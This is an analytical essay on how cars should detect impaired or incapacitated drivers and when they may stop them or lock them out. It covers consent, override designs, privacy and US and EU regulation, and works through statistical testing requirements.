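- whether the decision can wait
- whether he has already refused this kind of help

A chime can test fairly well whether a driver is responsive, but not whether he is able to make a decision about his own care. Touching the wheel shows only that he noticed the chime. He may not know that his chest pain could be a heart attack. A diabetic with low blood sugar may be awake and refuse help but be too confused to decide, while someone who has had a stroke may understand everything but be unable to speak. The car should therefore leave this assessment to a clinician on a voice line, who could ask the driver to explain in his own words what might happen if he carries on.

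Medicine also separates treatment from driving. A doctor can't force a competent man with chest pain into hospital, but she can tell him not to drive, and in many countries she may inform the licensing authority if he ignores her. The danger to others could justify this even if his risk of collapse is low. US police record about one crash for every 38,000 driving trips. According to studies that Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist cite, a driver somewhat above the usual US alcohol limit is about six times as likely as a sober one to cause a crash, so his risk is roughly one in 6,000 per trip. If half of all faints at the wheel caused a crash, the man with chest pain would be as dangerous as that driver if his chance of fainting on the trip were one in 3,000.

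Most chest pain has a less serious cause, and a car has no good way to estimate how likely that is. Unlike a doctor, it can let him drive while preparing for him to faint. It could offer to call a clinician, make its lane support more sensitive, and start an emergency stop sooner if he stops responding. This would protect other people without deciding for him whether he needs treatment.

### What buying or booking can settle

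The owner's agreement when she bought the car, which a carmaker might cite as consent to being overruled, does not cover her passengers or a husband, employee or friend who drives it. Robotaxi bookings have the same problem, because one person may book for three others. Protecting other road users can justify a stop without anyone's consent, so the missing consent matters only for help that benefits the occupant alone.

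Advance consent is most useful when someone can't answer. A regular driver could tell the car beforehand whom to call, what illnesses she has and which treatments she refuses, and the car could pass this on to the ambulance crew. Once she can answer, what she says should count for more than her earlier instructions, just as a patient may withdraw consent before an operation. A passenger who wakes up and says clearly that she is fine should be able to cancel the ambulance.

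If a driver programmed his car on Friday afternoon to refuse to start when he was drunk, his drunken objection at midnight may deserve less weight, because he made the earlier choice with a clear head.

Some passengers are glad of the intervention afterwards. Firefighters woke Ditto Kasendar in a Waymo, and he said that it "feels safer in a way" (Los Angeles Times, *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, 2026). His approval suggests that he would have agreed in advance, but another passenger might have been frightened or humiliated by strangers opening the door.

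### Forbidding the driver to take back control

Silva and Iqbal propose criminal penalties for breaking their ban on regaining control. Interfering with the vehicle would be a misdemeanour, or a felony if it carried fare-paying passengers.

The ban has some merit during the manoeuvre. If a drunk man grabs the wheel while his car is crossing to the hard shoulder, he and the car may steer against each other and cause a crash that either alone would have avoided. But the rule has no exception for cases where the car is wrong, even though Silva and Iqbal call 100% efficacy impossible. A sober driver who swerved to avoid a lorry that her car hadn't detected would be committing an offence. The penalty also seems unlikely to deter the people it is aimed at, since a man coming round from a faint will probably grab the wheel before he thinks about the law.

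In January 2026, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, asked the US House of Representatives to cut funding for the law meant to put impairment detection in new cars. *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (Dick, 2026) quotes his speech, in which he gives the example of a car that misjudges its driver. A mother takes her children to the grocery store before a snowstorm. She swerves for a pothole and then for a neighbour's pet, and pulls over for an emergency vehicle. Her car warns her that one more swerve will ground her. When she avoids an icy patch, it disables itself and leaves her stranded. The House rejected Massie's amendment by 268 votes to 164.

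Massie invented the example, and regulators have not yet written the rules that would determine whether a car could do this. But the error is plausible, since Brown and colleagues' detector flagged 41% of sober driving in a simulator. In Massie's story the car acts alone, so some of the replies to the law's critics miss his point. In The Independent's report, Chris Swonger, who heads a trade association for distillers, says that the law involves "no switch" and "no government control". A law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) also says that no federal agency could disable a car remotely, which contradicts Dick's description of the law. The article adds that the statute gives a driver no way to override or appeal a lockout and does not provide for human review.

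The right threshold also depends on the weather. If leaving a drunk driver on the road does 50 units of harm and stranding a sober one on a mild afternoon does 1, the threshold is about 2%. Stranding a family in a snowstorm might do 25 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 25/75, or a third. Under Silva and Iqbal's rule, the mother would also commit a misdemeanour if she managed to restart the car.

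### Comparing overrides

An override lets someone cancel the system's decision. The table compares four designs for a car that refuses to start.

| Override | Who gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | People on the road, when the driver really is drunk | Sober drivers, especially anyone escaping danger |
| Delayed, for example a new test after 15 minutes | Sober drivers whose false reading soon fades, such as those who used mouthwash | Anyone who cannot wait |
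| Remote human | Sober drivers who can explain themselves | Drivers with no phone signal, and those whose speech sounds slurred because of a disability |
| Recorded reason | Sober drivers, and anyone in an emergency | People on the road, when a drunk driver lies |

Suppose the 99.9% detector stops 1,000 drivers from setting off, of whom about 360 are drunk and 640 are sober. If the car let anyone drive after stating a reason, all 640 sober drivers could leave, but so could any drunk driver willing to lie. If one in ten drunk drivers lied, 36 would drive. At roughly one death per 10,000 drunk trips, the override would let about 178,000 sober drivers leave for each death it allowed. If half of the drunk drivers lied, that number would fall to about 36,000.

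The record is meant to discourage lying. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist think registration, reporting and the threat of prosecution could make an emergency override possible without encouraging misuse. They also observe that harsh punishment may do little to deter drunk drivers, possibly because few expect the police to catch them. A car that records a failed breath test alongside the driver's excuse makes getting caught much more likely, so the threat of prosecution should deter misuse of the override better than it deters drunk driving in general. It would still not deter someone too drunk to consider the consequences.

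A remote human could ask questions and judge the answers, but this would be expensive. If each of the detector's 354 million alarms a year took five minutes, the work would need about 17,000 full-time staff. It would make more sense to offer a retest first, then an override with a recorded reason, and to have people review the records afterwards. A driver whose medical condition keeps setting off the sensor would need a lasting exemption, so that they don't have to make the same appeal every week. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest storing exemptions, such as those for people who can't breathe normally, on an electronic driving licence.

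These overrides suit a parked car. In a moving car with an unresponsive driver, a 15-minute wait or a typed explanation would be useless. The best override there is the one emergency stops already have, where the driver cancels the stop by responding.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

Overrides help people whom the system flags, but the system monitors everyone. On the earlier US estimates, cars would monitor about 1,800 trips for each drunk one, and 2.8 million for each crash caused by illness. If people would pay one cent per trip to avoid being monitored, monitoring for illness would cost them the equivalent of $28,000 for each such crash, even if it prevented them all. At ten cents, it would be $280,000. These amounts may be worth paying, but they show how a slight dislike of monitoring can add up over many trips. Money is an imperfect measure of that dislike because wealthy people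 tend to be willing to pay more for the same benefit, as Nihlén Fahlquist points out in discussing safety.

She thinks drivers may not be entitled to as much privacy in a car as at home, because driving is so dangerous. But she points out that domestic violence kills many women every year, so deaths alone can't explain why monitoring would be acceptable in cars but not in homes. The argument is weaker still for a robotaxi passenger, who isn't driving and may prefer to be left alone.

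The camera's other uses also matter. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that each setting has its own norms about what information people may share and with whom. Waymo's support staff can use camera footage for cleanliness checks and when they detect rule violations, according to the Los Angeles Times. A passenger might accept a camera in case she collapses without accepting those other uses. Nihlén Fahlquist warns that people may get used to less and less privacy, so today's norms may only reflect what they have learned to put up with.

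An incident in San Mateo, California, in July 2026 shows both the use and the danger of cabin cameras. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo when the company disabled the car and alerted the police. According to *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (Los Cerritos Community News, 2026), an employee watching the cameras had reportedly mistaken one of the toys, which fired gel beads, for a real firearm. If the teenagers were shooting at people outside, Waymo had a reason to act whether or not they consented. But the mistake also put the teenagers in danger, because police officers who expect a real gun may shoot.

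Some designs intrude much less. An interlock needs only a breath sample, and Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist note that it doesn't have to store failed attempts to start the car. A driver camera could analyse its images inside the car and delete them within seconds unless an emergency stop begins. In a robotaxi, radar could check a passenger's breathing without recording her face, and the camera could stay off unless she failed to answer.

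## What regulators require before they accept such a system

As of December 2026, US law requires new cars to stop or limit impaired drivers, but the standard needed to put this into effect doesn't exist yet. EU law already requires new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road, and leaves those drivers in control.

### What Section 24220 orders

In the United States, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, directs the Secretary of Transportation to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. Under the definition quoted in NHTSA's February 2026 report, the technology must work passively and be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It may monitor how someone drives and identify accurately whether the driver "may be impaired", detect a blood alcohol level at or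 above 0.08 g/dL, or do both.

A system that only showed a warning light or reported the driver to a central station would presumably fall short. For alcohol, Congress has therefore chosen to let the machine decide whether and how the car moves. The definition sets no limit on false alarms or missed cases, so Congress left that value judgement to NHTSA. "May be impaired" could describe a driver with a 5% chance of being drunk, while "accurately" suggests a much stricter standard.

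The section guarantees little protection for a driver who faints. The part about driving performance does not specify a cause, so it could cover illness and fatigue, but a standard that dealt only with alcohol would also meet the definition.

NHTSA had to issue the final rule by 15 November 2024. In January 2024 it published an advance notice, a preliminary step in which an agency asks questions without proposing a text, and received more than 3,000 comments. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the mandate, noted on 24 October 2026 that the agency still hadn't formally proposed a rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the general legal test for vehicle safety standards. NHTSA's report gives no date. According to The Independent, even supporters expect no decision before 2027. Carmakers would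 then have another two to three years, so the first cars built to the standard are unlikely to appear before 2029.

### A test with the same result every time

That general test comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms. Objectivity matters because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without government approval before sale, and NHTSA tests some of them later. A manufacturer therefore has to know in advance whether its car would pass. In 1972, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court sent back a crash-protection standard because the agency had described the test dummy so loosely that two dummies fitting the description could have given different results for the same car.

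An alcohol sensor could meet this requirement. NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates the breath of a drunk person, and a laboratory could in principle set such a device just above or below the limit. The agency is exploring a similar device for touch sensors. It also needs to learn how the vehicle affects the measurement, but no production car has a breath or touch system to test, and carmakers have no standard to design for. Test vehicles in several states carry breath sensors from the DADSS programme and may help, but the driver has to breathe directly at these sensors, so they aren't passive.

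A camera system that infers drunkenness from eye movements is much harder to test than one that detects closed eyes. Euro NCAP can ask a tester to close his eyes, but a sober tester can't reliably move his eyes like a drunk one, and a tester who drank would not behave the same way twice. A laboratory could make the test repeatable by feeding the software recordings of drunk drivers, but this would bypass the camera, and a manufacturer that obtained the recordings could train its software on them.

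Automatic emergency braking shows how slowly such standards can take effect, even when the technology is common. Almost every new light vehicle in the United States has it, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule with stricter performance requirements. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the agency's proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. That concern would be greater for a sensor that no production car has.

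New rules also face a political obstacle. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one, according to the law firm Covington (2026). NHTSA published 14 deregulatory rules on a single day in June 2026, so meeting that ratio is less of an obstacle than the preference for deregulation behind it.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

American drivers have already rejected one system that stopped cars from starting. From August 1973, NHTSA let carmakers choose between automatic crash protection, such as airbags, and an interlock that blocked the starter until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Nearly all carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. A dog or a heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting.

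Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed drivers on the road and found that 59% of those in interlock cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. About four in ten drivers of interlock cars had found a way round the interlock. In October 1974, Congress forbade NHTSA to require belt interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. It later lifted the time limit, but NHTSA still may not require interlocks.

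The episode also affected the legal test. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), a federal appeals court held that NHTSA must consider public reaction. It remarked that a system could hardly be called practicable if it annoyed motorists so much that they disconnected it, and gave the interlock as its example. NHTSA now lists consumer acceptance among the issues it must resolve before it can propose a rule under Section 24220.

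The belt interlock is only a partial precedent for an alcohol sensor. It mainly protects the person it annoys, whereas stopping a drunk driver protects everyone near him. Drivers also had to buckle up on every trip, while a sober driver wouldn't have to do anything for a passive sensor unless it made a mistake. However, at 99.9% specificity, a sober driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly locked out about once a year. That could well be enough to turn people against the sensor, and a driver wrongly locked out would have a stronger complaint than drivers in 1974 who didn't want to buckle up.

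### Attempts to repeal the mandate

Opponents in Congress have tried to repeal Section 24220 and to cut off its funding. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records the defeat of Massie's amendment to defund it on 22 January 2026. Roy (2026), a Texas Republican, proposed repeal in April in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), a Missouri Republican, did the same in May.

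Also in May, the House transportation committee voted 37 to 27 to reject Scott Perry's amendment to strike the section. Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* notes that the subject belongs to another committee and that Perry said he would try again on the House floor. He could not, because the highway bill never came to a full vote. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that Congress will extend the current highway law again and leave negotiations to the new Congress in January 2027. According to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026), Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, has said that those talks will not start from scratch.

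Opponents did better in the House Appropriations Committee. In early June it approved the 2027 transport funding bill by 34 votes to 27, with an amendment that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) objects that the amendment would replace a duty to act with a statement that the Secretary "may study" the technology. The committee vote doesn't change the law, but if both chambers passed the ban and the president signed it, the ban would have almost the same effect as repeal for as long as Congress kept renewing it.

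*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the May text of a bill to modernise vehicle safety law, would put mild pressure on NHTSA by requiring it to publish a plan every two years that lists what is delaying each overdue rule.

Safety ratings can put pressure on carmakers without action from Congress. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features that address impaired driving and similar risks to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering including information about such technology in its car ratings. Carmakers that want a good rating might then install detectors before any law requires them, and could start with milder actions than a lockout.

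### European warnings that leave the driver in control

In the EU, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Under Regulation 2019/2144, every new car has needed a distraction warning since 7 July 2026. The detailed rules require a warning once the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for about 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The car does not have to brake or steer in response.

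All new cars have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024. A system can pass the approval test with an average sensitivity of little more than 40%, which means it can miss more than half of the drowsy drivers. This is defensible for a warning, because a driver it misses is no worse off than he would be without it, unless he was relying on it to wake him. An emergency stop system with the same sensitivity would also be better than nothing, but a carmaker that advertised it as a rescue system would be misleading people.

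The regulation also requires both warning systems to work in a closed loop, which means they keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. A carmaker therefore can't connect the distraction camera's output to a central station. To report an unresponsive driver, it needs a separate function with its own legal basis for sending information out of the car.

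### The AI Act and data protection

The EU's AI Act gives makers of "high-risk" systems detailed duties, such as risk management, human oversight and record keeping. These duties do not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in an approved vehicle. Instead, the Act obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Someone designing an emergency stop should therefore look mainly at vehicle law and expect it to include more of the AI Act's duties over time.

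How the Act treats a camera system depends largely on what the software infers. The Act restricts emotion recognition, but its recitals exclude physical states such as pain or fatigue, and mention systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. Anger is an emotion, so software that infers it from a taxi driver's face would fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work unless the employer had a medical or safety reason. Drunkenness is presumably a physical state, though the recital doesn't mention it. The same camera and neural network could produce all of these labels, so adding one output might move a manufacturer's system into a different legal category.

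The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a reading about someone's heart as health data, which a company may process only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Another ground allows processing to protect the life of a person who is physically unable to consent. This seems to cover a driver who has lost consciousness, but not the earlier monitoring that a heart sensor needs to detect a change, because the driver is still awake then and can consent or refuse.

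Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Lawyers could argue about whether a two-minute stop on the hard shoulder is significant enough, but an automatic trip to a hospital probably is. The article allows exceptions, including for decisions authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on health data, protecting life isn't a sufficient legal ground, and the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A specific law would be a better basis than a consent form that only the buyer signed.

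A detect-and-report design may not escape Article 22 either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that probability. A car that sends "30% incapacitated" to an operator who dispatches a crew whenever the figure exceeds 20% would be in much the same position. The ruling is a legal reason for companies to give operators real discretion and the information to use it.

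### When a health function becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Medical purposes include diagnosing, monitoring and predicting disease. Authorities look for the stated purpose in the label, the instructions and the advertising. A function that stops the car when the driver "does not respond" has a road-safety purpose. If the manufacturer advertises that the same sensors can detect a heart attack, it is claiming a diagnostic purpose.

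Software that informs a diagnosis is expensive to get approved because it usually needs an independent assessment, with stricter requirements if a mistake could cause serious harm or death. A heart-attack detector would fall into one of the higher-risk classes, so its manufacturer would need clinical evidence from patients. Few carmakers could supply this, because the evidence about heart sensors in cars comes mostly from healthy volunteers or early prototypes.

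Carmakers therefore have good reason to claim less. This does no harm for an emergency stop, because the car needs to stop whatever the diagnosis. It becomes a problem if the car sends its readings to a dispatcher who uses them to choose between a patrol car and a cardiac crew. The manufacturer might describe the readings as general information, but the dispatcher would be using them as untested medical evidence. It would be safer for the car to send only what it can measure reliably, such as how long the driver has failed to respond, and open a voice line.

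### Who pays for a wrong stop

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. They remain liable after the sale for as long as they control updates. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it may presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. If a car stops in front of a lorry because its software misread the driver's face, the driver may therefore not have to prove how the neural network made the error.

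The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost time or a missed job interview. A manufacturer would therefore pay for the rare false stop that injures somebody, but usually nothing for thousands that only strand people. When the system misses a case, the injured person has to show that the public was entitled to expect the system to notice it, which will depend partly on what the carmaker promised. Because manufacturers are liable for only some of the harms, one that set its threshold to minimise its legal costs would probably choose a different threshold from the one the public would choose, so regulators shouldn't leave the threshold to the courts.

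### What rules for automated vehicles add

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown that he is available. If he doesn't take over when asked, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It doesn't have to estimate how likely he is to be ill. This reverses the usual presumption about drivers, as well as medicine's presumption of capacity, but it is fair here because a mistake leads at first only to a warning.

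In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a wider global regulation on automated driving systems. The US delegation supported it, but the regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes its own rule, as Covington explains. NHTSA also plans to update its guidance on remote assistance.

German law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. When the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the occupants immediately. This is close to the combined design, in which the vehicle stops automatically and a person then speaks to the occupants. But the duty begins only when the vehicle stops, so it doesn't help someone who collapses while the ride continues normally. The implementing rules also require supervisors to have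 technical qualifications, such as an engineering degree, but not medical ones. The same law makes the German ethics commission's ban on weighing people by personal features binding.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, and vehicles without one. A vehicle that asks its user to take over has to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. If there is no such user, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves the details to regulations, including whether "problems" covers a passenger who stops breathing while the vehicle is driving normally. The government could settle this with one sentence in the licence conditions. It could also give the operator a deadline for noticing the problem, which California's 30-second rule does not set.

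### What an approval file should contain

None of these laws asks for everything that a regulator would need to judge an emergency stop or a lockout. Taken together with the problems of detection and consent, they suggest a file with the following contents:

- A list of the conditions on which the system may act and the actions it may take for each. "No response to a warning" could permit a stop and a call for help. Anything the list omits, such as choosing a hospital, stays off limits.
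- The intervention threshold for each action, the ratio of harms behind it, the reasons for that ratio, and the results under other ratios.
- Both error rates, per trip and not per video frame, with separate figures for groups such as older drivers, people with darker skin, people who wear glasses and people with relevant disabilities.
- A test that another laboratory can repeat with the same result.
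- The ways in which a driver can cancel an action or appeal against it, and what the system does when a sensor, the steering or the phone connection fails. NHTSA's proposed changes to its braking rule include procedures to check that a car detects its own malfunction and tells the driver.
- A record of every intervention, including those that the driver cancelled.
- The name of the person who approved the system and knew its error rates. The British Act already provides for a nominated individual who is answerable for the safety information that a company gives to regulators.
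- A plan for monitoring the system after sale, with an error rate at which the manufacturer will switch it off.

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An American highway bill that never reached a vote would have required one for automated trucks, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*.

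Existing crash recorders can't supply the records. Haling (2026), in *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols*, reports that an amended US rule took effect in June 2026 and phases in longer pre-crash recording between September 2028 and September 2031. The version NHTSA adopted in December 2024 extends the recording from 5 seconds to 20. Under Euro NCAP's timetable, a car travelling at 100 km/h may take about 25 seconds to stop after its driver's eyes close. If a lorry hit the car just as it stopped, a 20-second recording would miss about the first five seconds. More fundamentally, these recorders save data when there is a crash, so most false stops would go unrecorded. Emergency stops need their own log of what the system measured, when it warned the driver and how the driver responded. The car could still delete all data from uneventful trips.

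### How many trips a manufacturer has to test

Suppose a regulator will accept an emergency-stop system only if it wrongly stops fewer than one trip in a million. A manufacturer runs a trial in which the system makes no false stops. The trial must be long enough that a system over the limit would be unlikely to get through it by luck.

If the true rate of false stops is r, and trips are independent, the probability of n trips without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the trial must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

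**(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

The smallest n that satisfies this is about 3 million. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trouble-free trips to get the upper limit on the rate. If each car makes 1,000 trips a year, 3,000 cars could complete the trial in a year.

A single false stop would make that trial inconclusive. The manufacturer should therefore plan for some in advance, at the price of a longer trial:

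| False stops in the trial | Trips needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

It has to choose the row before it starts. If it could keep driving until the results looked good, the confidence would be less than 95%. Even a system that wrongly stops only one trip in 10 million, a tenth of the limit, would have a 26% chance of failing the shortest version of the test by making at least one false stop in 3 million trips.

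A limit of one false stop per million trips would allow about 227,000 false stops a year across the 227 billion trips Americans make. On the earlier rough estimate, sudden illness causes about 80,000 crashes a year. Suppose the system prevented half of them. If leaving an ill driver at the wheel is 50 times as bad as a false stop, as it might be where there is an empty hard shoulder, the benefit equals the harm of 2 million false stops, and the system is clearly worthwhile. If it is only 4 times as bad, as it might be when the car has to stop in a live lane, the benefit equals the harm of 160,000 false stops, which is less than the harm of the 227,000 allowed. The same error rate could therefore be good enough for one kind of stop and not for the other, so the regulator should set a separate limit for each.

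Measuring error rates for separate groups takes far more driving. If 1% of drivers have a certain disability, an ordinary fleet would have to make about 300 million trips to include 3 million by those drivers. A manufacturer could recruit drivers with the disability, or the regulator could accept a looser limit for each group. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trips with no false stops, which 300 drivers could make in a year. A test of that size would at least reveal a system that fails badly for the group.

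Measuring missed cases poses the opposite difficulty, because it takes few trials but the events are rare. A system has to catch 29 out of 29 collapsed drivers to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such drivers. Illness causes a crash about once in 2.8 million trips, so a fleet would need roughly 81 million trips to encounter 29 of these crashes. Manufacturers will have to use actors and simulators instead, and the regulator should treat the resulting sensitivity as provisional until real cases accumulate.

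A manufacturer could collect much of the evidence about false stops without stopping anybody, by running the detector silently in cars already on the road and recording when it would have intervened. This overstates the number of false stops, because it includes those that drivers would have cancelled after a warning, but it errs on the side of caution. Somebody would still have to find out whether each driver was really well, perhaps by checking whether they kept driving normally for the next few minutes.

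Each software update that changes the detector also weakens the old evidence, but monitoring after sale can quickly replace some of it. A million cars at the permitted rate would produce about 19 false stops a week. If an update doubled that rate, the manufacturer could see the change within a fortnight, provided the cars reported every stop. Relying on complaints is much slower. By the time NHTSA opened an investigation into false automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, drivers had made 18 complaints, some about trucks that had stopped completely in their lane. In November 2026, Land Line reported that the investigation was still open.
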